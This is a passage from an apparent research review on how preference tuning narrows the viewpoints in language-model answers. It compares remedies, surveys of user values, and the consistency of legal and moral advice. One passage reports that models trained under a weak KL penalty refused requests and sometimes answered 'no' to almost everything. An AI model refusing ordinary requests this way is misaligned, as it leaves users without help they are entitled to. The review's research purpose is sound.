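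The experiments establish this only for perspectives that the prompt spells out. A real user may give only a hint, and Dierking and colleagues did not test whether recognition training helps a model detect hints. They also ran each training configuration only once and trained on one value at a time, whereas developers of commercial chatbots train for many goals at once.

### New inputs

Experiments mostly contradict the idea that narrowing also makes a model fragile, so that it does badly on inputs unlike its training data. One might expect this fragility because a biological lineage with only one form can do well for years and then die out when conditions change.

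Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on an early Llama model. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. They also tested instruction-following models on two new sets of prompts, the harder of which packed several steps into each prompt. GPT-4 judged the responses, and RLHF did better than supervised fine-tuning on both familiar and new inputs.

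RLHF's advantage in robustness was less consistent. When the inputs changed, both kinds of model lost about the same amount of performance on the news articles and the easier instructions. The RLHF models lost much less only on the hardest instructions.

To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF summaries were much more alike in wording and embeddings, but the contradiction score showed no meaningful difference. In early tests on the instruction-following models, they found no meaningful difference in variety, perhaps because their measures suit short texts. The clearest gain in robustness and the clearest loss of variety therefore come from different tasks. These results are good evidence that a model can narrow and still handle new inputs, but not that narrowing makes it robust.

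They also tried to recover the lost variety by strengthening the KL penalty, which should keep a model closer to its more varied starting point, but both performance and variety fell. The formula for the ideal optimum evidently predicts poorly what this adjustment does in practice.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, repeated the test of transfer from Reddit posts to news articles with newer models and more training methods. The table gives some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The percentages show how often an AI judge preferred the model's summary to the reference summary. "Teacher" means a larger model wrote the preferred summaries. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores each response against others to the same prompt.

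| Training | Reddit posts | News articles | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on Reddit | 60% | 36% | 0.46 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, on Reddit | 90% | 58% | 0.24 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on both | 62% | 57% | 0.31 |
| DPO on the teacher's news summaries | 96% | 79% | 0.07–0.08 |
| GRPO on news, with the teacher's preferences | 87% | 80% | 0.25 |

Results from a model trained with DPO on Reddit posts give some support to the idea that narrow models are fragile. Its win rate fell by 32 percentage points from Reddit posts to news articles, compared with 24 points for the more varied model trained with supervised fine-tuning. The DPO model still did much better on news.

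The models that learned from the teacher are stronger evidence against the idea. The model trained with DPO on the teacher's news summaries produced almost no variety, yet it won 79% of comparisons on news. That result is weak evidence about robustness because the model had trained on news. But it also won 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts, which it had not trained on.

The lack of variety does not explain this success either. GRPO did about as well on news, though its summaries varied more than three times as much by embedding distance. When Karouzos and colleagues had the teacher write summaries of Reddit posts instead, DPO's win rate on news was only 63%, so most of the benefit came from training on relevant articles.

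A judge that reads one response at a time will miss some of the harm from narrowing. The models that learned from the teacher copied its template, in which a summary opens with "The article discusses" and goes on to what "the author" argues or advises. About 10% of their summaries followed it closely, compared with 0.2% of the human ones. The template does no harm in a single summary, but someone who reads 50 a day would probably find them monotonous.

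A habit learned in one setting can also carry over to another where it fits badly. Models trained on answers from an engineering forum tended to answer cooking questions like engineers, explaining a roast turkey in terms of heat and fat. When the researchers told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style, most of these models lost only three or four percentage points, though users might notice the difference.

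All of these experiments change the questions, whereas bet-hedging mainly protects a lineage against a change in the *best answer* to the same question. A narrow summariser can handle a new kind of article because good summaries of new and old kinds have much in common. The results are therefore evidence against treating low entropy as a general sign of fragility, but they don't test robustness to a change in values.

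### Repeated sampling

Variety is useful when software can generate many attempts and check which one is right. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical methods and 40% use coordinates. If the starting model used both methods equally often, then by their formula, tuning with a penalty of 0.1 reduces the share of coordinate solutions to 1.7%.

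If a problem can be solved only with coordinates, and using them always works, the tuned model has a 16% chance of solving it in ten attempts, while a model that uses coordinates 40% of the time has a 99.4% chance. If the problem can be solved only with classical methods, the tuned model solves it on the first attempt 98% of the time, compared with 60% for the varied model. Narrowing therefore improves the chance of solving a typical problem in one attempt but reduces the chance of solving an unusual one in many attempts.

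Slocum and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model either with DPO or with Soft Preference Learning, their method of giving entropy its own weight. The models made 128 attempts at each maths problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hard problems from GSM8K, Soft Preference Learning did 10% better than DPO after 128 attempts, and it matched DPO's 128-attempt result after only 84. With a single attempt, the more varied models did worse.

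An imperfect checker can still be useful. Kirk and colleagues generated 16 responses from a model with only supervised fine-tuning and used a reward model to select one. On summaries, this did better than RLHF with the same kind of reward model, but it did worse on instruction following. Users receive only the selected response, so the variety serves only to find a good one. The method takes much more computing because it discards 15 of every 16 responses.

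For many questions of value, only the user can check the answers. A user who wants a slogan can easily read ten and choose one, so a model that writes the same slogan ten times is clearly less useful. It is harder to check ten pieces of advice about whether to move a parent into a care home. Repeated sampling also has no benefit if each user sees only one answer.

### Adding variety through the training objective

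Raising the temperature is the simplest way to get more varied answers, but it soon damages the text. Temperature affects every token, so a small risk at each one adds up over a whole response. If the chance of a nonsensical token rises from 0.1% to 1%, the chance that a 200-token response contains at least one rises from 18% to 87%. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a DPO model at a temperature of 1.4 begins a story about a doctor and ends in fragments of computer code.

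Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the probabilities of whole responses. Doubling the weight on entropy relative to the rest of the penalty takes the square root of the odds between two responses, so a 90/10 split becomes 75/25. The better response is still more likely, and nonsensical responses remain very unlikely.

Slocum and colleagues compared the methods on every pairing of three measures of quality with three of variety. Soft Preference Learning gave a better tradeoff than raising DPO's temperature in all nine comparisons, and in six it also beat sampling methods that exclude the least likely tokens. Quality still fell at high entropy settings, but the text rarely became nonsense.

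One measure of variety was an AI judge's rating of how much responses disagreed with one another. Disagreement rose with the weight on entropy, so the method makes responses vary somewhat in substance, but it doesn't distinguish real differences in values from random inconsistency.

### Choosing rare but good examples

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO objective but changes the pairs of responses that the model learns from. Ordinary DPO on a model's own responses contrasts the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. This method instead collects a group of responses that score near the top and a group that score near the bottom, then contrasts the rarest response in the top group with the most common one in the bottom group. Widening the two groups increases variety but somewhat lowers quality.

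The researchers first asked models to invent random people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. The original Llama-3.1-8B named more than 10% of its people Astrid. On average, distinct names, cities and jobs made up 24% of its valid answers. Ordinary DPO, with new responses generated during training, lowered that share to 9%, while the new method raised it to 54%.

In a second task, the models listed five words that might appear in a story with a given title. With moderately wide groups, the new method produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, and a reward model scored its quality 6.4% lower. When the original Llama model turned the words into one-paragraph stories, those from the new method's lists had only about 15% more distinct words than those from DPO's lists, and their quality score was about 2% lower.

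This variety is all in names and words. Lanchantin and colleagues did not test whether the stories expressed different ideas, or whether the method works on questions of value. The method accepts any measure of variety, so developers could choose the pairs by how rare their viewpoints are. But the method would then promote rare views just because they were rare, as long as the reward model scored them well enough.

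### Setting the shares of viewpoints

Dierking and colleagues propose a more direct method, stance-distribution matching. The developer specifies how often each viewpoint should appear, and training adds a penalty when the model's answers depart from those shares. Let $p(s)$ be the share that viewpoint $s$ would have after ordinary RLHF, $q(s)$ its target share, $\beta$ the KL penalty and $w$ the weight of the new penalty. The ideal shares are then proportional to

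$$p(s)^{\beta/(\beta+w)}\;q(s)^{w/(\beta+w)}$$

Suppose ordinary tuning would make 99% of condolences secular and the developer's target is 70%. The secular share would be 94% if the two penalties had equal weight, and 77% if the new penalty had nine times the weight of the other. In theory, the method changes only how often each viewpoint appears. Within each viewpoint, the model gives the same responses in the same proportions as after ordinary RLHF. This would avoid the usual tradeoff in which more variety means more bad answers.

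The researchers tested the method in two runs. In each, they rewarded one side of one cultural dimension and set target shares for another, and an AI judge placed every reply on the seven-point scale. In the first run, the rewarded side's share rose from 43% early in training to 97%, and the divergence from the target on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second run, the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67, a proportionally smaller improvement, because the reward and the target pulled some answers in opposite directions.

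This is direct evidence that training can restore variety in the substance of answers, though it comes from only two runs. The researchers did not test whether the resulting models remain steerable. Their targets also gave no weight to neutral replies, which fell from 24% to 14% in the second run. Users who prefer a balanced answer may see this as a loss.

In practice, the method matches the shares of answers across all the questions about a dimension, not for each question separately. A model could meet the target by always giving an individualist answer to one question and a collectivist answer to another. Someone who sent "I'm struggling with a loss" a hundred times might still get a hundred secular replies.

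### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) blames the preference data for much of the narrowing. People tend to prefer familiar text, so raters may choose the more typical of two equally good responses. If typicality adds $a\ln\pi_0(y)$ to a response's score, the tuning formula becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{1+a/\beta}\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r(y)$ is now the score without this bias. Suppose two responses are equally good and the starting model gives them 70% and 30% of the time. If $a$ equals the penalty, tuning makes the split 84/16. If $a$ is five times the penalty, the more typical response gets over 99%. A model can therefore collapse even when nobody really prefers one answer to the other. This is compatible with the explanations that blame the penalty or the reward, because the bias enters through the score and a weak penalty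 amplifies it.

The proposed remedy needs no training. The user asks the model for five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, instead of asking for one joke. The most typical response to a request for one joke is a well-worn joke, but a typical response to a request for five contains several different ones. In creative writing, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as ordinary prompting, with no reported loss of factual accuracy or safety.

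The model is hedging within a response if users see the whole list, and across responses if software draws one item according to the stated probabilities. The model writes these probabilities as text, and they may not match the share of users who want each answer. The items in a list differ in substance when they serve different values, but five secular condolences would not help a religious user.

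| Remedy | What it changes | Cost in quality | Variety of substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Preference Learning | Weight on entropy in training | Worse single attempts at maths; lower quality at high settings | Some, by an AI judge's ratings of disagreement |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | Which pairs the model learns from | 6.4% lower score on story keywords | Not tested; gains were in names and words |
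| Stance-distribution matching | Shares of viewpoints in training | Little in theory; fewer neutral replies in one run | Yes, in two preliminary runs |
| Verbalized sampling | The prompt | Longer responses | Possible, if the listed answers serve different values |

The four experiments measured how varied the answers were, but not whether more users received an answer they wanted. Judging whether the added variety is worth its drawbacks requires evidence about what users want and how often models already provide it.

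## Surveys of what users want and what models offer

Zhang and colleagues, who devised the bereavement example, also surveyed people about what they want chatbots to say. They recruited 3,000 adults through the polling company YouGov in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population by age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, jokes or help with writing, and picked a favourite from four short answers to each.

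Two of the four answers were at opposite ends of a value dimension, and a third was balanced between them. Llama-3.3-70B wrote these three as instructed, and the researchers selected them by hand. The fourth was the model's default answer.

For 70% of the prompts, the answers differed along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which prioritise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which prioritise individual autonomy. For a user redecorating a living room, the survival answer emphasises practicality and durability, while the self-expression answer emphasises personal style.

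### What people chose

The researchers scored a traditional or survival answer as 0, a balanced one as 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression one as 1. They averaged each person's scores on each dimension. In every country the averages clustered around 0.5, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. The results were similar across the five countries, so a user's nationality would be a poor guide for a model that tries to adapt to that user's values.

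These averages are weaker evidence of lasting differences between people than they appear to be. The main analysis excludes every choice of the default answer, which made up 61% of choices in the United States. A typical American saw about 14 prompts across the two dimensions, which left fewer than three scored choices for each. If everyone had picked at random among the other three answers on three prompts per dimension, only 26% of people would average exactly 0.5 on a given dimension, and the rest would fall above or below it.

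In the choices that the scores leave out, participants picked the default answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. If the remaining American choices were split equally among the other three answers, a model that gave each answer as often as people chose it would match a user's choice only 42% of the time. Always giving the default would do better, as in the 70/30 example. It would also do better in India, but would still miss 65% of choices there.

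People may have liked the default for reasons other than its values. When the question was how many Grammy awards Taylor Swift has, the default answer included a number, while the collectivist answer had praise for the producers and songwriters instead. A participant with no objection to collectivism could easily reject that answer because it lacks the number.

### What the models offered

Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 models and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare each reply with the balanced answer from the survey. GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' own for 80% to 91% of the survey answers, depending on the language and dimension. In English, nearly all the models' averages were on the secular-rational and self-expression side, where they matched only 41% of participants' scores.

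The 41% is hard to interpret because, with three scored choices per dimension, about 40% of people choosing at random would average 0.5 or more on both. The figure also leaves out the times people preferred a model's default answer. The evidence that the models resemble one another is stronger. A judge that is wrong in 10–20% of comparisons could shift the averages somewhat, but it probably would not put 21 models on the same side by mistake.

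A few models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi, but random sampling in English did not produce a similar shift. When Zhang and colleagues ran every model 20 times at a temperature of one, no model's average ever fell on the survival side.

An average over many prompts can hide variety in the answers to each one, so the researchers also examined sets of four replies to a single prompt. Between 60% and 80% of the sets contained no traditional answer, and the same was true of survival-oriented answers. Sampling at ordinary temperatures therefore varies the wording much more than the values, so a developer who relies on it is hardly hedging over values.

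### Asking for four different answers at once

One model produced much more variety when Zhang and colleagues asked it for four answers at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. The method resembles verbalized sampling, except that the prompt asks for different values instead of probabilities.

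When GPT-4o wrote four replies together to the user who wanted to chat while putting off work, one suggested spending just five minutes on the task and another defended slowing down. Across the survey's everyday prompts, all four values, including the traditional and survival ones, appeared in more of the sets of replies written together than in sets sampled independently.

The researchers then tested how each kind of set affected tuning. They took about 5,500 training prompts from PRISM and collected candidate answers in three ways: independent samples from one model, independent samples from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from one model. GPT-4o played the role of a user with consistent values, for instance by always choosing the most traditional answer. The researchers tuned a model on these choices, and GPT-4o then compared the tuned model's replies with the original model's.

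The table shows how often Llama-3.3-70B won this comparison after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A model that had learned nothing would win 50% of the time.

| Value the judge favoured | Independent samples, one model | Independent samples, 21 models | Negatively correlated samples, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
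| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

A single judge made every choice, so disagreement between raters can't explain the poor results in the middle columns. The candidates were too alike for the judge's choices to carry much information. Adding 20 more models hardly helped, because they had the same leanings. Negatively correlated sampling had the highest win rate in 31 of 32 comparisons, which covered four training methods, two model sizes and four values.

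When the same judge chooses the answers and marks the results, the marks measure how well the tuned model learned that judge's preferences, which real people may not share. Zhang and colleagues also consider their positive result weaker than their negative one because they tested the method on only two value dimensions.

When the researchers used reinforcement learning on the narrow sets to reward traditional or survival values under a weak KL penalty, the models tended to refuse requests, and some answered "no" to almost everything. The researchers had to strengthen the penalty to prevent this.

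### How preference data can keep a view out

Suppose a model sends a religious condolence 2% of the time, and a developer shows 1,000 people four independent samples each. About 78 people will see a religious condolence. If 30% of people prefer one, about 23 of those 78 will choose it. The other 277 people who prefer one have to choose a secular reply, so their choices are recorded as preferences for secular replies.

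A careful developer could still estimate the 30% from the 78 informative sets, to within about five percentage points. But in the next round, if tuning follows the formula for the ideal optimum with a penalty of 0.1, the religious condolence falls to about four in a million replies. Another 1,000 people would almost certainly never see it, so no analysis of their choices could show that anyone wanted it. Early narrowing can therefore perpetuate itself even if developers keep collecting new preferences from a representative public.

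The same thing can happen within a conversation. As *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) explains, PRISM took all candidate answers for later turns from whichever model the user preferred in the first. A user who picked the best of several similar answers would then see only further samples from the model that produced it.

Zhang and colleagues tried to break the cycle with Community Alignment, a public dataset of about 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. They generated the candidates with negatively correlated sampling. Of the prompts, 2,582 have choices from at least ten people.

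Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the candidate replies in the dataset, so any view that this model never expresses is still missing. Participants also marked only their favourite of the four, so the order of the other three is unknown. A religious user's second choice might be a balanced reply or a secular one, and the difference would matter a great deal to a developer who wanted to give everyone the same answer.

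Developers can also collect conflicting ratings and then lose the disagreement when they combine them. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared ways of combining such ratings before training a model to be less toxic. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity the most, and averaging did nearly as well. Taking a majority vote achieved about two thirds of the largest reduction, and using only unanimous ratings about a sixth. The toxicity results do not show that raters in the minority liked the resulting answers any better.

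### Whether models can report or reproduce a population's preferences

A developer who knows how users' preferences divide can work out whether a model should give the majority's answer, ask the user a question or cover both views. Surveys are slow and expensive, so several researchers have tested whether models can supply this information instead.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 attempts. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so it was partly following the instruction. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of attempts.

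Their measurements also show why raising the temperature helps so little. For some prompts, the top option's log-probability exceeded the next one's by 14. Temperature divides this gap. A 70/30 split needs a gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 17. OpenAI's maximum is 2, which still leaves odds of about 1,100 to 1 in favor of the top option.

Jang and colleagues compared two methods of reproducing real opinions with GPT-4o, using 100 questions from Pew, an American polling organisation. In one, the model answered each question as 100 different people, each with a given age, sex, race, education, income and party. In the other, it estimated the distribution of answers directly. They measured the error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the real poll. The error was 46% for the simulated people and 22% for the direct estimate.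 A smaller test put the same question to the same simulated person 50 times. For 57% of the pairs of person and question, all 50 answers were identical.

Preference tuning is only partly responsible. In the OLMo-2 family, the error in following a stated distribution rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. DPO added about as much error as supervised fine-tuning, whereas in Olmo 3 supervised fine-tuning removed most of the variety.

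In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in three pairs of base and tuned models, using 59 Pew questions about economics. The base models were better at producing varied individual answers, and the tuned models were generally better at estimating the overall distribution. For the largest pair, the error in simulated answers was 0.27 for the base model and 0.43 for the tuned one, while the error in direct estimates was 0.22 for the base model and 0.19 for the tuned one. Claude Opus 4.6, which they tested only on estimates, had an error of 0.14.

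The base models have a modest advantage. Assuming that all the options are equally popular gives an error of 0.27, and the base models had a lower error in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They did much better on a measure that gives credit for choosing a neighbouring option.

The tuned models also made the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans about twice as large as they are among people, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. A tuned model that adapts to a user's stated identity may therefore give a stereotyped answer.

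*SimBench* (2025) also finds that tuned models tend to be more accurate on questions where people agree, and base models on questions where people disagree. Collapse would produce this pattern, because a model that always gives the most popular answer is off by 5 percentage points if 95% of people choose that answer, but by 50 if people split evenly between two answers.

Direct estimates are promising, but their accuracy may depend on the topic. Newspapers and polling companies publish a lot about political opinion, and much less about how many bereaved people want a chatbot to mention faith. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine models to estimate people's preferences among airports, restaurants and products. Each model's estimates were consistent, but the models disagreed substantially with one another, even when they were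 different sizes of the same model, so they can't all be right. A good match on average can also mislead, and *Speak vs. Know* (2026) concludes that neither a model's answers nor its stated estimates are a faithful simulation on their own.

For a chatbot, estimating what share of users want each kind of answer is the more useful ability. A model that can estimate that 30% of users want a religious condolence has a good reason to ask the user or to mention faith briefly, and neither requires choosing answers at random.

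### How far one balanced answer would go

The preference scores in the five-country survey centre on 0.5, but these averages do not show how often people chose the balanced answer, or that it would suit most of them. Someone who chose the traditional answer half the time and the secular one half the time would also average 0.5 without ever choosing the balanced one. People chose the default answer often enough that the balanced one can have received at most 39% of choices in the United States and 65% in India, and probably far fewer, since two other answers shared those choices.

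Some of the balanced answers are also rather poor. Readers on both sides might dislike one answer to a question about a famous Peruvian tradition, because it describes a festival that reflects "machismo and marianismo" and also celebrates the empowerment of women.

The evidence for balance is better on political questions, which Community Alignment's ready-made prompts avoid. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate answers to questions on 20 contested issues, including abortion and gun control. Each balanced answer gave one short paragraph to each side and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. On average, approval of these answers differed by less than 5% between the two sides, and was less than 10% lower than people's approval of answers written from their own side.

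This kind of balanced answer resembles conservative bet-hedging, since it is rarely anyone's favourite but everyone rates it fairly well. Suppose each user rates it 10 points out of 100 lower than an answer from their own side. If 70% of users are on one side, giving everyone that side's answer adds 7 points to the average rating through the majority's higher ratings. The average still falls if the minority rates that answer more than 23 points below the balanced one, which seems likely for abortion and unlikely for living-room furniture. With a 95/5 split, the majority's answer always gives the higher average, because the minority would have to rate it 190 points lower to cancel the gain, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

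A user could approve of a balanced answer and still choose a one-sided one every time, so approval is an easier test to pass than choice. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect with an AI judge. When the judge estimated whether a single user would feel that the whole response represented their view, it often favoured a response that took one side. The researchers changed the judge's instructions to reward responses that included the user's view among others. This suited their models better, but it measures something different.

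Balance therefore fails mainly those who want support more than information. A paragraph on faith followed by one on secular counselling may not comfort a widow who hopes for a prayer. Balance also does little for someone who holds neither of the two positions the answer describes. Stray and colleagues found lower approval when the question was politically charged, so strong feelings may make any answer harder to accept.

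Both surveys recorded people's reactions to answers as they read them, and usually someone else had asked the question. These reactions are a reasonable guide to which metaphor or decorating style a user will like, but a worse guide to which advice will help, because the value of advice often depends on what happens later. Someone who is putting off work may prefer the chatbot that defends slowing down, then wish by the evening that it had suggested spending five minutes on the task.

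## Studies of advice and decisions where consistency matters

An answer that depends on chance can do harm when someone asks a chatbot who would win a lawsuit, what a symptom means or whether an act is wrong, or when an organisation uses a model to score exams or job applications. The kind of harm can differ from case to case. Chance matters little when a chatbot is only suggesting a metaphor.

Dhingra sorts tasks into four contexts by what the answer is for, and asks whether each context favours sameness or variety.

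| Context | Goal | Usually favours | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Correct facts and sound reasoning | Sameness | Hallucination |
| Safety | Keeping to set limits, however the user phrases the request | Sameness | Giving in to a rephrased request |
| Interactional | Usefulness and novelty | Variety | Everyone gets the same idea |
| Societal | Fair representation of groups | Variety | Leaving out or stereotyping minorities |

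For factual questions, the framework penalises differences in meaning but not in wording, so two differently written programs are equally good if they produce the same result. For open-ended conversation, it favours variety between users but consistency for each user. A model can achieve both by adapting to each user, so variety does not necessarily require random answers. Dhingra gives no rule for tasks on which the contexts conflict.

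### Answers about law and medicine

A model that gives contradictory answers to a question with one right answer must be wrong some of the time, but if it were made consistent, it might give a wrong answer every time.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured this kind of inconsistency on hard cases. They took 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 model to change the names and summarise each case as three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. They then asked three other models which side should win. Each model answered every question 20 times, at a temperature of zero.

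Claude-3.5 changed its verdict on who should win at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini-1.5 on 50.4%. These differences are substantive, because the researchers compared only the verdicts and ignored the wording of the analysis. The results also show that a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers in practice. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that a company's servers may do the same sums in a different order, which produces tiny rounding differences. If two tokens are almost equally likely, such a difference could change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the response.

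It isn't clear how much of this inconsistency is error. The judges had also disagreed about these cases. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found none of the analysis unsound. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, argues that identical questions should yield identical answers, but accepts that several answers may be viable where the law allows more than one approach.

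The three models mostly gave inconsistent answers on different cases, so most of the variation seems to come from quirks of each model rather than from the cases being close. A smaller part seems to come from real legal doubt, because the inconsistencies overlapped somewhat. All three models were inconsistent on 24 questions, compared with about 12 if their inconsistencies had been unrelated, and the correlations between models were between 0.12 and 0.18.

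Claude-3.5 was more consistent than GPT-4o but no more accurate. It gave inconsistent answers to about a quarter as many questions, but agreed with the real court in 52.9% of its answers, compared with 53.9% for GPT-4o and 46.4% for Gemini-1.5. Making a model repeat itself would stop it giving two clients opposite answers, but would probably not make those answers any better.

The exact percentages are weak evidence about current models or ordinary legal questions, because all three models date from 2024 and the researchers chose cases that had divided judges. But any rate of inconsistency would create the same problem for clients. Suppose a model favours one side in 14 of its 20 answers. Two clients who ask it the same question will get opposite answers 42% of the time, and neither will learn that the case was close. A reply that calls the case close and explains what the outcome depends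 on would serve both clients better, and the model could give it every time.

In medicine, too, a model can give the same answer every time and still be honest if the answer includes its uncertainty. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2025), includes an example in which a user feels dizzy after standing up too quickly and asks what is wrong. A reply that only states the diagnosis violates the spec. The recommended reply names the typical cause, a sudden drop in blood pressure, but adds that there are many other possibilities and explains when to see a doctor.

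### Moral advice

A moral dilemma has no agreed answer to check advice against, so contradictory advice about it isn't an error in the same sense. It is still a concern because a person's moral judgement may depend on which reply they happened to get.

In December 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. The questions differed only in wording, but ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. In a study published in 2023, the researchers showed people one of these replies, then asked whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Among those who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% approved of pushing the stranger after reading an argument for the sacrifice, compared with 25% after reading an argument against it.

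Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether ChatGPT's advice persuaded people because of its arguments. They deleted the argument from some replies and left only the recommendation. They also told some people that the advice came from a "moral advisor". The table shows the share of the 1,269 participants who thought it right to push the stranger.

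| Source and form of advice | After advice to sacrifice one | After advice not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

Neither the argument nor the source made a statistically significant difference, even though removing the argument changed most of the text that people read. Reversing the recommendation changed the judgement of at least 43 people in 100. Variation in how a chatbot justifies the same advice is therefore probably much less important than variation in the advice itself. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a dilemma welcome any advice that relieves them of the decision and find reasons for it afterwards.

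The effect is probably smaller outside the experiment, because the researchers counted only participants who could correctly recall both the advice and its source, which excluded those who had paid little attention. Every participant received advice, so the experiment does not show how much each recommendation changed what people would otherwise have thought.

These results are a poor argument for always giving the same *one-sided* answer, although they are often a reason to want chatbots to be consistent. Suppose ChatGPT argued for pushing the stranger to half of its users and against it to the other half. About 48% of them would then approve of pushing. If it always argued for pushing, 70% would approve, and if it always argued against, 27% would. Contradictory advice makes each person's judgement more arbitrary, but its effects on the whole population largely cancel out. A fixed recommendation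 moves everyone in the same direction, so if it is wrong, they share the mistake. Hedging is valuable to a lineage because it protects against shared mistakes of this kind. Krügel and colleagues also worry about how much power chatbots give developers over people's moral judgements.

A fixed answer that takes neither side avoids both problems. By the time of the follow-up, ChatGPT reliably recognised the trolley dilemma and no longer advised either way. This is harder to do for the dilemmas people actually face because, as Krügel and colleagues point out, a chatbot may not recognise a question as a moral one. Lowering the temperature would not be enough either, because the original contradictions came from differently worded questions. A model can answer each wording the same way every time and still give contradictory answers to different wordings.

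Even a short conversation may have lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated a set of moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to change their judgements and four others with a control chatbot. The first chatbot made their judgements stricter or more lenient, as instructed, while the control had no effect. The shifts were large, at 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and had grown to 1.0 to 2.1 two weeks later. Participants did not realise that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

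This was a small study of deliberate persuasion, and no participant received contradictory advice. But if ordinary advice has even a fraction of this effect, a user who happens to get one recommendation instead of another may still hold the resulting view weeks later.

### Like cases and shared rules

Fairness matters in decisions about people even when nobody can say which decision is correct. Treating like cases alike means giving the same result to two people who differ only in irrelevant ways. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives the example of two students, Mike and Maria, who submit the same proof of Pythagoras's theorem. If the model gives Mike 5 out of 5, it must not give Maria 4.5.

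A model can break this rule without any prejudice. Suppose it gives the proof 5 with a probability of 80% and 4.5 with a probability of 20%, whatever the student's name. Two identical proofs then get different marks 32% of the time. An auditor who compared the average marks of boys and girls would find no gap, but many students would still have cause to complain about their marks. The model could, however, word its comments differently for each student without treating anyone unfairly.

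Applying the principle means judging which differences are relevant. A student's sex has no bearing on a proof, but a patient's age may matter to a diagnosis. Dhingra notes that leaving out characteristics such as age and race can help a model avoid stereotypes but also make its medical conclusions less accurate.

Courts take consistency seriously. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme cite James Shull, a Virginia judge who decided a difficult child custody question by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court permanently removed him from the bench.

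The main objection to consistency comes from research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations rely on the same system. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary rule does limited harm when one employer uses it, because a rejected applicant can try elsewhere. If every employer uses it, the rule can shut the same person out of a whole field. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan prove that employers who share a ranking algorithm can end up with worse hires overall, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the method each would have used alone. When employers use different methods, they make different mistakes, so one can hire a good candidate whom another has underrated.

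To see how much a shared rule can matter, suppose that 100 equally qualified people apply to the same ten employers, and each employer makes 40 offers, for 400 in total. If all ten employers use the same ranking, the same 40 people get ten offers each and the other 60 get none. If each employer instead chooses at random, independently of the others, an applicant's chance of getting no offer is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, so on average fewer than one of the 100 applicants gets none.

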